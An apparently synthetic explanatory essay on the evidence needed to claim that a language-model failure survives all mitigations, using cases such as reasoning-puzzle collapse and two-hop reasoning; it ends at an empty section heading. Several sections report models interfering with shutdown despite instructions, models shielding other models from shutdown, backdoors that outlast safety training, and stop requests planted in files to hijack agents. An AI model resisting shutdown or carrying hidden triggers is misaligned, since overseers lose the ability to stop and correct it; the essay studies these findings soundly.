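# How to establish that a model failure survives all reasonable mitigations

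## What is claimed when a failure is said to survive every mitigation?

Research on the safety of language models produces many negative claims. A persistence claim is that an unwanted behaviour remains under every remedy in some class. An inability claim is that a model lacks a skill, so no method in some class would bring it out. People act on both. For example, a hospital may reject a model because no instruction stops it from inventing references, and a developer may release one because its testers could not get useful weapons advice out of it.

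The claim that a failure survives every mitigation is hard to support, because a single mitigation that works refutes it and no finite list of failed mitigations proves it. It is also vaguer than it looks, since two readers can accept the same sentence but take it to mean quite different things.

### One form for two claims

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) concludes that "prompted mitigations cannot repair" a failure on questions with an unstated condition. For example, when a user asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most leading models answer "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed. The researchers tried four prompts on ten models: reason step by step, list the preconditions, break the goal into parts, and imagine the crucial resource absent. Every scenario had a twin without the unstated condition, where the obvious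 answer was right. Across all 40 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy on the originals changed by between −8 and +11 percentage points, while the gap between originals and twins widened by 28 to 65 points. The prompts made the models more cautious on both versions but hardly better at telling when caution was needed.

The same paper's review of earlier work includes the inability claim that language models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning. The source is a 2024 conference paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, but the citation leaves out the word "Yet."

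Both sentences deny that something exists. Call any change to a model, its input, its tools or its surroundings an intervention, if someone makes it in order to change what the model does. An intervention meant to remove a failure is a mitigation, and interventions meant to bring out a model's best performance are elicitation. Now count each wrong answer as a failure. "The model cannot do this task" becomes "its failure rate stays high under every elicitation", and the two claims share one form:

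The claim is that the failure rate F of model version v on task set D stays above a threshold t under every intervention m that meets three conditions. The intervention belongs to class M, a search with budget B can find it, and its side effects are no greater than c.

∀ m ∈ M(B): if cost(m) ≤ c, then F(v, m, D) > t

The budget, B, covers labour, computing power, data and access to the model. A claim that no mitigation within this budget works could mean that a particular team spent B and found no mitigation that works, which is a matter of record. It could also mean that nobody who spends B would find one, which is a prediction about other searchers, some of them luckier or more skilled. Papers often make the prediction when they have evidence only for what one team found.

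Persistence claims and inability claims differ in what they exclude from M. Side effects matter a great deal for persistence, since a prompt that fixes the car-wash error by making a model overcautious about everything is not an acceptable fix. They hardly matter for inability where the skill is dangerous, because an attacker who wants a recipe for a toxin does not care if the altered model has become useless at French. Inability claims need a different restriction, which excludes interventions that simply supply the answer.

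### What changes when a term is missing

Authors seldom write out all the terms, and they most often omit the class M. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that depart from a document they are summarising, sometimes with no sign of it in the summary. It concludes that prompt-based mitigation "cannot be considered a solution", but the examples behind that conclusion come from one model, GPT-4o, under one mitigating prompt condition. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which tests marking schemes that models write for use as training rewards, makes a narrower claim. An instruction to reward faithfulness to the evidence left many of the schemes open to exploitation, and the paper concludes only that this instruction does not eliminate the problem in the chain of models it tested. That conclusion would still be true if somebody wrote a better instruction.

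*ImpossibleRubrics* also shows how much the conclusion depends on the threshold, t. After the instruction, an adversary could still exploit the three models' schemes on 22%, 36% and 49% of a hard subset of cases. The failure persists in all three models if t is zero, in two if t is 30%, and in none if t is 50%.

Unless a report states how much effort went into looking for a mitigation, readers cannot tell whether the failure is hard to fix or the search was too short. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) measured how many consecutive rounds of automatic prompt revision each type of error survived. Some errors went away only after repeated revisions, so a team that stopped after the first would have reported them as persistent.

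Claims that leave out the tasks used for testing tend to leave out the mitigation's side effects too. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to judge whether an agent's preferences settle a comparison between two bundles of items. Prompting moved the models along a trade-off between answering too readily and abstaining too often, so a test set with only one type of case would have shown either a large improvement or a large decline. Worked examples of the bundle problem barely helped when the uncertainty came from an item the agent had never ranked.

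That paper's finding that no single prompt was safe across models is also weaker than it may sound, because every model could still have a prompt that works. A specific caution improved the answers of Claude and Gemini, but left the open model OSS-120B with an accuracy of 0.27 on one type of case and 0.93 on the other. A claim that the failure persists requires evidence that at least one model fails under every prompt.

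The claim should also specify the model version. Li and colleagues, who collected their data in May 2026, warn that companies may change models behind closed interfaces before a paper appears. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety research group, gives the opinion that "current models" are not capable enough for targeted sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on selected tests. Such loose wording becomes outdated faster, because each new release adds models that the author had never seen.

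### The classes of intervention

The table lists the main classes roughly in order of the access they require. An API is an interface that lets customers send text to a model without having a copy of it. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Intervention | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Instructions in the input | Any user |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Solved cases in the input | Any user with solved cases |
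| More computation per answer | Length of reasoning, or number of attempts | API settings, and a way to choose among attempts |
| Tools and scaffolds | The program around the model: search, memory, a loop in which to act | API and engineering time |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights, by training on demonstrations | The weights, or a developer's fine-tuning service |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights, by rewarding the model's own good attempts | The same, plus a reliable way to score attempts |
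| Edits to internal activations | The network's intermediate values while it runs | The weights, and control over the running model |
| Changes to pretraining | The data and method of the original training | The developer's position and budget |

A null result for prompts logically implies nothing about fine-tuning, but it can still be evidence if there is a good account of why the prompts failed. Li and colleagues have such an account. Under every prompt and in every model, at least 91% of the correct answers came from responses that mentioned the hidden prerequisite, and the prompts worked by making models mention it whether or not it applied. They therefore predict that any intervention on the written reasoning will fail in the same way. A test with more computation per answer fits this prediction. In four models, extended reasoning greatly increased the bias towards caution, and raising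 the allowance from 256 to 16,384 tokens (units of text) barely changed that bias. They did not test fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The team also edited activations in two open-weight models, copying an internal state from a run whose prompt spelled out the condition into a run whose prompt did not. In Qwen3-14B, the edit shifted the log-odds towards the right answer by 6.4 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 600, and it barely affected the twins. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had no effect. Activation editing therefore worked in at least one model, while prompting had failed. But the team ran the prompt experiment on ten models it reached through APIs, so the result does not cleanly show that editing can fix a model on which prompts have failed.

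A null result in a more invasive class of mitigations does not settle the gentler ones, because methods with deeper access to a model are not necessarily stronger. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried to recover skills that they had deliberately hidden in models. They found that steering the activations was ineffective where a few worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well, and that fine-tuning did best.

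Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put several of these classes on one scale. They treat a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights as a program that has access to the model, and they measure its length in bits. The complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

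C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the unmodified pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The smaller SmolLM3 stopped improving only when programs reached about six gigabytes. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training on a subset of examples among medium-length ones, and added weights among the longest.

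On this scale the classes nest, and a null result below a given length does not rule out anything longer. It does not settle the shorter lengths either, because there are 2^4358 strings of 4,358 bits and any search visits a tiny fraction of them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can compute the minimum length of a program that reaches score δ. Each such program found gives an upper bound on that length, but an inability claim ("nothing shorter than b bits reaches score δ") needs a lower bound, which experiments of this sort do not supply.

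### Showing a skill, having it, and hiding it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) applies the everyday distinction between what someone does and what they can do to models. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the skill. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot contain a French–English dictionary, since the model would then only need to look words up.

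A capability is hidden from someone if some prompt elicits it but they don't know which one. The same skill can therefore be hidden from an auditor but not from a hobbyist. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a hard-to-find prompt might still elicit it.

The dictionary test also applies to claims that a failure persists. When Li and colleagues added one sentence stating the hidden condition outright, accuracy on the original questions rose in all fourteen models they examined, including from 76% to 94% in Qwen3-14B. That sentence is literally a prompt that greatly reduces the failure, but it also acts as the dictionary, because it tells the model the condition and noticing the condition was the whole task. The successful activation edit used an internal state copied from a run with the same sentence, so it also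 depended on someone having noticed the condition first.

A correct output under a reasonable prompt is not quite enough to show that a model has a skill. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will give the correct sum of 23 and 34 without adding anything. The philosophy of ability has an old analysis that handles such cases, on which a person can do something if they would succeed were they to try. Applied to models, this means that a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, a scaffold) in which its output reliably succeeds whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. A tester can judge whether output is directed at a sum without assuming that the model has a mind, by checking that the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does.

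The "if" helps with negative claims because it excludes refusals and answers aimed at something other than the task. A test in which the model declined every question is therefore no evidence of inability. To call a model unable, a tester must still rule out every set of background conditions, and a real test covers only some of them. If a model's outputs are almost never directed at the task, the tester has too few cases to judge.

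### Eliciting and teaching

The dictionary test works fairly well for prompts, which people can read, but it is harder to apply to fine-tuning. A demonstration of a correct answer might show a model which of its existing skills to use, or it might teach the model part of a skill it lacks. Thousands of demonstrations might teach the whole skill.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the difference in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would need to encode the correct answer. The lower the probability the model gives that answer, the more bits it needs. They add up the bits over all n examples, then subtract n times the average number of bits per answer that the finished model needs on fresh examples.

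EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to input xᵢ under the weights just before training on that example, and L_test is the average test loss under the final weights θ*. The remainder is called the excess description length, and it estimates how much generally useful information the model took from the data. When the answers are random, it is about zero however long training lasts, because nothing the model learns carries over to new cases.

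Eliciting a capability should take few bits of information, far fewer than teaching one. Even a single example can provide a lot of that information. If a model is in effect choosing among 1,024 ways of responding, an example that fits only one of them removes ten bits of uncertainty about how to proceed. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper with experiments on the same measure, found that a few bits in one example were often enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, similarly found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

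These results make the boundary measurable but not sharp. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model multiplication in ordinary operator notation turned a later teaching task into an eliciting one and cut the information that task needed by a factor of 10 to 100. So whether fine-tuning "merely elicits" depends on what the model's earlier training contained. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the measure depends on the training algorithm. It is also little help in explaining a failed run, because it is near zero whenever training doesn't improve performance on fresh examples, whether the skill was absent or the method was bad.

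Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line in terms of behaviour. A language model gives almost every string of text a probability above zero, so "can produce" in the strict sense excludes almost nothing. They propose accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets. Ordinary sampling finds behaviours in basins, while those in tails appear only after many attempts. Behaviours behind barriers require a chain of unlikely steps, and a last group has no support in the model at all.

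Training that keeps a model close to its starting point mostly shifts probability among behaviours already within reach. For two answers a and b, with rewards R and a parameter β that sets how strongly training holds the model to its original distribution p₀, the new distribution q satisfies

log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

An answer that starts out a thousand times rarer than its rival overtakes it once the reward difference divided by β passes about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. On a benchmark this looks like a sudden new skill. Repeatedly sampling the original model can show whether it already produced the answer occasionally. The choice of training method doesn't settle the question, since supervised fine-tuning can teach solutions the model would never have reached, and reinforcement learning can merely make rare answers more common. Li and Liu acknowledge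 that accessible support has no unique estimator and shifts with the model, the decoding method, the evaluation signal and the budget. This is a reason to state the budget in any claim of inability, because "absent" has no settled meaning without it.

Successful fine-tuning also does not settle what a model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it gives no estimate of the gains from tools, scaffolds or very large training runs.

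### Reasonable for whom?

Which mitigations count as "all reasonable mitigations" is a judgement about who would apply them, with what skill, and at what price. A company that buys access through an API can rewrite its prompts and build a scaffold, while the developer can also retrain the model. A failure may therefore survive everything the company could reasonably do but far from everything the developer could. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which studies models that give up sound positions under argumentative attack, separates prompts that work through a closed API from methods that require the weights. It rates the cost of each, from low for a simple system instruction to very high for a combination of methods that need the weights.

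For inability claims, the relevant person is whoever might misuse the model. For a deployment that does not change, Redwood Research reduces the question to comparing the testers' labour and skill with those of the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outclass the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, but they do not outclass the whole community that works on open models. Deployments also change as scaffolds and training methods improve after release, so an amount of testing that was ample one year may be too little the next. Redwood therefore proposes repeating the evaluation as methods advance. Once anyone can download the weights, however, a later test can show that the earlier claim has failed, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

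### What errors cost

Accepting a false inability claim is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that testers who fail to elicit a skill, and so underestimate a model's potential for harm, could cause catastrophic deployment decisions. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. When a true inability claim is rejected, the developer delays a product or pays for safeguards against something the model cannot do.

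The balance is different for persistence claims. If people accept a false one, a simple fix goes unused, and researchers may abandon the work that would have found it. If people dismiss a true one, a company adds an instruction, sees its original test improve, and ships. But the failure may have moved to cases that nobody was testing, as the twin questions of Li and colleagues show. A cautious decision-maker will therefore doubt the inability claim and act on the persistence claim, even when the searches behind the two were equally limited.

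## How have earlier claims of this kind fared?

Other researchers have had time to respond to several well-known negative claims from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models involved. Two of the four claims discussed here are about persistent behaviours, namely that some models interfere with being shut down despite instructions not to, and that a hidden behaviour outlasts safety training. The other two are that models lack an ability, either to solve long puzzles or to combine two facts without writing out any steps.

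### Instructions to allow a shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer it was running on would be shut down. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, with or without the instruction.

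Critics replied that the models had conflicting orders, since a model that is shut down cannot finish its problems. So Palisade wrote four longer instructions. One told the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and another set this out as a formal exception to the task. A third put the order in capitals, and the last added that it took priority over any other instruction. Interference became less common but did not stop, and codex-mini still interfered in 47% of tests after being told to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished.

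Palisade had by then run over a hundred experiments, but the post describes only a handful of wordings meant to stop the behaviour. Many of the experiments tested explanations for it instead. Moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, made interference more common, as did warning the model that it would never run again. Asking the model to let "the machine" be shut down, instead of "yourself", reduced interference only in o3. More reasoning effort made little difference to most models but more than doubled the rate of interference in o4-mini.

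Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times with each wording of the prompt. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, uses a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a model as compliant only if its next action lets the shutdown go ahead. A model that inspects its environment before complying therefore fails. Gemini complied 7% of the time with no instruction about shutdown, and 84% of the time when it was warned in advance and ordered to comply.

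The team could read Gemini's reasoning, but OpenAI did not show Palisade its models' reasoning. In the runs that failed despite the warning, Gemini wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Sometimes Gemini took no action because it had concluded that this was how to accept a shutdown, which also counted as a failure under the strict measure.

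The team therefore rewrote the instruction to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and that the model should comply by continuing to request tasks. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same text, tuned only on Gemini, also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. Palisade's clearer wordings worked less well than the team's when the team tested them in its own environment.

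A commenter on the Palisade post had reached much the same result from a different diagnosis. The commenter suspected that these models act as if an automatic grader will score their work, as one often did during training. The new prompt described a grader that would award points for the task unless the model learned of a coming shutdown, after which it would award points only for shutting down. Interference fell to 0 of 100 runs in o3 and o4-mini and 1 of 100 in codex-mini. The o3 result is the most convincing because the commenter had refined the prompt on the other two models.

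Google DeepMind changed both the environment and the measure, so either change could have produced its result. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, the write-up of a one-week training project, removes most of that doubt because it used Palisade's own code and measure. o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs under one of Palisade's wordings and in none under wording adapted from Google DeepMind's.

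Palisade's later paper extended the test to thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of arguments that AI systems will be hard to turn off, reports Palisade's rates for the three most capable models. These rates appear below with the others. Google DeepMind's figures are for any failure to comply immediately, and the rest are for interference.

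| What the instructions said | Model | Failure rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order to allow shutdown | o3 | 79% | *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* |
| No order to allow shutdown | o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 | 88–95% | Thorstad |
| No order to allow shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | Google DeepMind |
| Comply with shutdown | GPT-5 / o3 / Grok 4 | 0% / 2% / 72% | Thorstad |
| A shutdown may come; comply with it | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | Google DeepMind |
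| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | codex-mini | 47% | *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* |
| The same, in the system prompt | o4-mini | 15% | BlueDot |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | Grok 4 | 67% | Thorstad |
| It outranks literally any other instruction | Grok 4 | 2% | Thorstad |
| It comes first, and here is how to comply | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 0% | Google DeepMind |
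| Much the same, in Palisade's environment | o4-mini | 0% | BlueDot |
| Points for shutting down once notified | o3, o4-mini / codex-mini | 0% / 1% | Commenter on the Palisade post |

For every model in the table, somebody found a wording that brought the rate to 2% or less. The strong reading of Palisade's finding, that these models resist shutdown however clearly people instruct them, is therefore wrong for this environment. The evidence does support a weaker reading, that an operator cannot assume that a sensible instruction will work. Palisade's wordings look about as clear to a human reader as Google DeepMind's, and people found the difference only by running both. The successful instruction also told the model what to expect and what to do, so an operator could write it only after foreseeing the situation. Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work in other environments.

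The two sides still disagree about what the fix means. A commenter below the Google DeepMind post argued that the models had worked out that staying on helps them finish the task, and that an explicit order merely outweighed this. On that view, instructions can patch the bad behaviours people foresee, but the reasoning behind them remains and can produce others. Someone replied that models do resist a shutdown that blocks their current task, but that there was no sign here of a general drive to stay on. The prompt experiments cannot settle the disagreement, because both views predict that a clear order works. In terms of the last section, the two sides disagree about whether F should measure the interference or a disposition behind it.

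Thorstad adds that the persistent cases came mostly from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, on one task with little at stake. He also cites Google DeepMind's result as evidence that clearer instructions remove the problem, but Grok 4 was not among the three models that result covers.

### Stop requests to the models of 2026

The best evidence for newer models comes from a different test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming and command-line tasks, then recorded what a model did next. They counted a model as non-compliant if it refused, asked to postpone or kept working. This is a milder failure than interfering with a shutdown, so the rates can't be compared directly with Palisade's.

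The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request to stop came from the trusted operator, and their instructions listed stopping as an available action. Across seven models and 63,000 trials, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on one set of coding tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers and 3.6% on command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 1.1% on both benchmarks. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Some models checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine, and still did not stop. This accounted for 61% of non-compliance in the developer sessions.

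In separate runs on the two benchmarks, Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as plain text with no way to check them. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5's non-compliance rose from zero with the check to 23% without it, and Qwen's was 47.5% without it. In most of the additional failures, the agent silently carried on. The check is a change to the scaffold, a kind of intervention hardly explored in the 2025 exchange over wordings. It did not always help, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance on the command-line tasks was slightly higher with it.

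An unverified request may also come from an attacker, so stopping is sometimes the wrong response. When the researchers hid a stop request in files and query results that the agent had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, Grok 4.6 stopped in 15, and Qwen never stopped. A prompt that made models obey every stop request would get a perfect score on Palisade's test, but it would also let anyone who could plant a line of text stop the agent. This is the kind of side effect that the term c represents, and none of the 2025 tests measured it.

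In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off with a simpler test. They told twelve models either to wait and give up a higher payoff or to act and accept a lower one. Seven mostly obeyed both orders, so a user could stop them but also exploit them. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 could be stopped without being exploitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both orders.

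The cause of scheming is also newly disputed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research in which scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. The same article reports a university study in which models protected other models from shutdown, even though, according to the researcher Song, the prompts did not stress the goal's importance. If that holds up, removing this emphasis greatly reduces scheming for self-preservation but does not stop models from protecting each other.

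### Collapse on long puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers made a broader claim about model reasoning in general. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The models had to list every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the list.

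Every reasoning model tested fell to near-zero accuracy beyond some puzzle size. On Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but models began to collapse at seven or eight. On River Crossing, most collapsed at three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their token limit.

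Letting the models make repeated attempts did not help on the largest puzzles, however much computation the team allowed. Giving them the algorithm to carry out brought no meaningful improvement on Hanoi or on Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. The team also turned off random sampling for one model, DeepSeek-R1, and the collapse remained. The team concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

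*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment largely written by the model Claude Opus, correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Apple had tested such cases and scored every answer as a failure. The revised Apple paper drops these cases but keeps its conclusion about the puzzle, because most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

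Lawsen's other objection, that the models ran out of output tokens, weakened the claim less. At ten tokens per move, an allowance of 64,000 tokens holds the full solution for twelve disks, and the models failed well before that. Lawsen accepts this but suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, citing one model's statement that it would abbreviate its list. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the mistakes come too early for this to explain them. With eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it usually came within the first hundred of about a thousand. Abbreviating an answer would leave out moves at the end, but it would not explain an illegal move near the start.

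Lawsen also changed the form of the answer, asking for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. Several models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for proper statistics. Apple replied that such programs are probably in the training data and that the study was about reasoning, with tools deliberately left out. Each side is right about a different D. Writing the program shows that the models knew the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, which contradicts the headlines that models cannot reason. It does not show whether they can carry out a thousand moves one by one.

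Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, re-tested both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the problem of length, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue struggled at four disks, often moving back and forth without end. Among solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably handled a case with 100 pairs when the boat held four, but four or five pairs remained hard when it held three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and Apple's curve for that puzzle mixed hard cases with impossible ones.

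A few months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) showed that a prompting method without tools could get a model through a long Hanoi puzzle. It describes a system that makes a separate model call for each small step and takes a vote among several answers. The system completed a puzzle of more than a million moves, roughly what twenty disks require, without an error. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split the task, but they had asked for several moves per call and had not used voting, so their null result came from a weak version of an intervention that works.

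In *LEAD*, a paper from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple itself, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) then found where simple voting fails. On Checker Jumping, most moves are easy for a given model, but it gets a few wrong more than half the time, and extra votes don't correct those errors. The hard moves differ from model to model, which suggests that the puzzle itself is not the obstacle.

Their remedy is to have the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its single-move answers disagree. It makes these predictions from the current position and from the one before, throws out any that contradict moves already made, and votes on the rest. With the strategy supplied and no tools, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces a side, which take 195 moves, whereas splitting alone had failed beyond 11 pieces a side. GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 a side, which take 323 moves. In the Apple study, models collapsed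 on 24-move versions. Some of that difference must come from newer models, but o4-mini's gain over plain splitting comes from the method.

The newest re-test still found the collapse. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) ran six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small cases but fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that varied with the task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The models of late 2026 are several releases newer, so these results do not settle how those models would perform.

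The paper also reads too much into the abruptness. It treats a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of real reasoning. But it also gives the formula that undermines this reading. If each move is right with probability p and the moves are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is

P(success) ≈ p^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model that gets 99% of moves right at every size would solve five-disk puzzles 73% of the time, seven-disk puzzles 28% and nine-disk puzzles 0.6%. Its accuracy on whole puzzles appears to collapse, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. The paper defines the threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, so this model would have one too.

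A constant error rate does not fully explain the results either. Shojaee and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and a constant rate would not produce that difference except by chance. Something about larger puzzles seems to make single moves harder. This is a real finding about writing out a long solution in one response, but it falls far short of showing a barrier to reasoning.

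### Two facts and no written steps

Suppose a model has learned who composed an opera and, separately, where that composer was born. If asked where the opera's composer was born, the model can write down the name and then recall the birthplace. Whether it can also answer without writing down the name matters for safety, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning rely on it to write out hard thinking.

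In 2024 Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, so that no answer could come from memorised text, and asked questions that required combining two of those facts. The models answered well when they could write out their steps. When they had to answer at once and had learned the two facts from separate documents, they did no better than chance. The researchers called this the two-hop curse and suggested that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without writing out their steps.

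The authors later withdrew the general claim and dropped the word "curse" from the title of their revised paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). The original null result still holds when both facts are invented. But models could answer without written steps when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training. The invented fact rules out a memorised answer, so these successes show that the models can combine two facts without writing out the steps.

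Testing with invented facts was a sensible precaution against false successes, but it made the models look less capable than they were. Knowledge from a brief round of fine-tuning seems harder for a model to use than knowledge from pretraining, so a test of only invented facts was a poor guide to how models use the rest of their knowledge. The revision leaves open how the ability grows with model size, so it offers little guidance on the models of 2026.

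### Behaviour that outlasts safety training

Hubinger and colleagues claimed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that training can fail to remove a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could persist through three kinds of standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward), and adversarial training (in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them).

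In some cases adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The models behaved well on the inputs developers had anticipated but still behaved harmfully when the real trigger appeared. A developer who measured the failure rate only on the anticipated inputs would have seen an improvement.

This claim, that a backdoor *can* survive these kinds of training, was easier to establish than the other three because a single model in which one does survive is enough to show it. A later method that removes backdoors would not contradict it. The claim would become easy to refute only if someone extended it to say that no training removes such behaviour, or that ordinary models, in which nobody has planted a backdoor, contain similar hidden behaviour, neither of which the experiment tested.

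### What went wrong, and what held

| Claim | Diagnosis | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| Models interfere with shutdown despite clear instructions | Narrow class of interventions: few wordings tried as fixes | Sensible instructions can fail, and some models of 2026 still carry on after a verified request to stop |
| Reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity | Faulty test for River Crossing; narrow class of interventions, with no voting on single moves; wrong scope in the conclusion about reasoning | Models tested up to April 2026 still fail on long solutions |
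| Models cannot join two separately learned facts without written steps | Wrong scope: true of two invented facts, false in general | The failure on two invented facts |
| A backdoor can survive standard safety training | Sound result for the three kinds of training, on the survey's account | The original claim, which leaves other kinds of training open |

The original measurements were not invented or badly miscounted in any of the first three cases. BlueDot reproduced Palisade's effect, the models in Apple's paper did make illegal moves, and the two-hop failure is still in the revised paper. The problem was drawing a general conclusion from the specific things that had been tried. Outsiders exposed this with little work, since a commenter and a one-week project were enough to show that the right wording stops o4-mini from interfering.

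Four hand-picked cases do not establish a base rate for how often such claims fail. These cases became famous, and famous claims attract rebuttals, while a dull negative claim may go unchallenged for years whether or not it is true. The record would also have looked worse if the selection had included the image classifier defences that later attacks broke, or the verdict against activation steering that later work overturned.

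## How is the space of mitigations searched?

A common way to look for a mitigation is to write a few prompts that should work and check whether the failure goes away. Testing a prompt takes almost no effort, but there are far more possible prompts than any team can write by hand. Four studies from 2026 show that a short search can establish very little.

### A few prompts, written by hand

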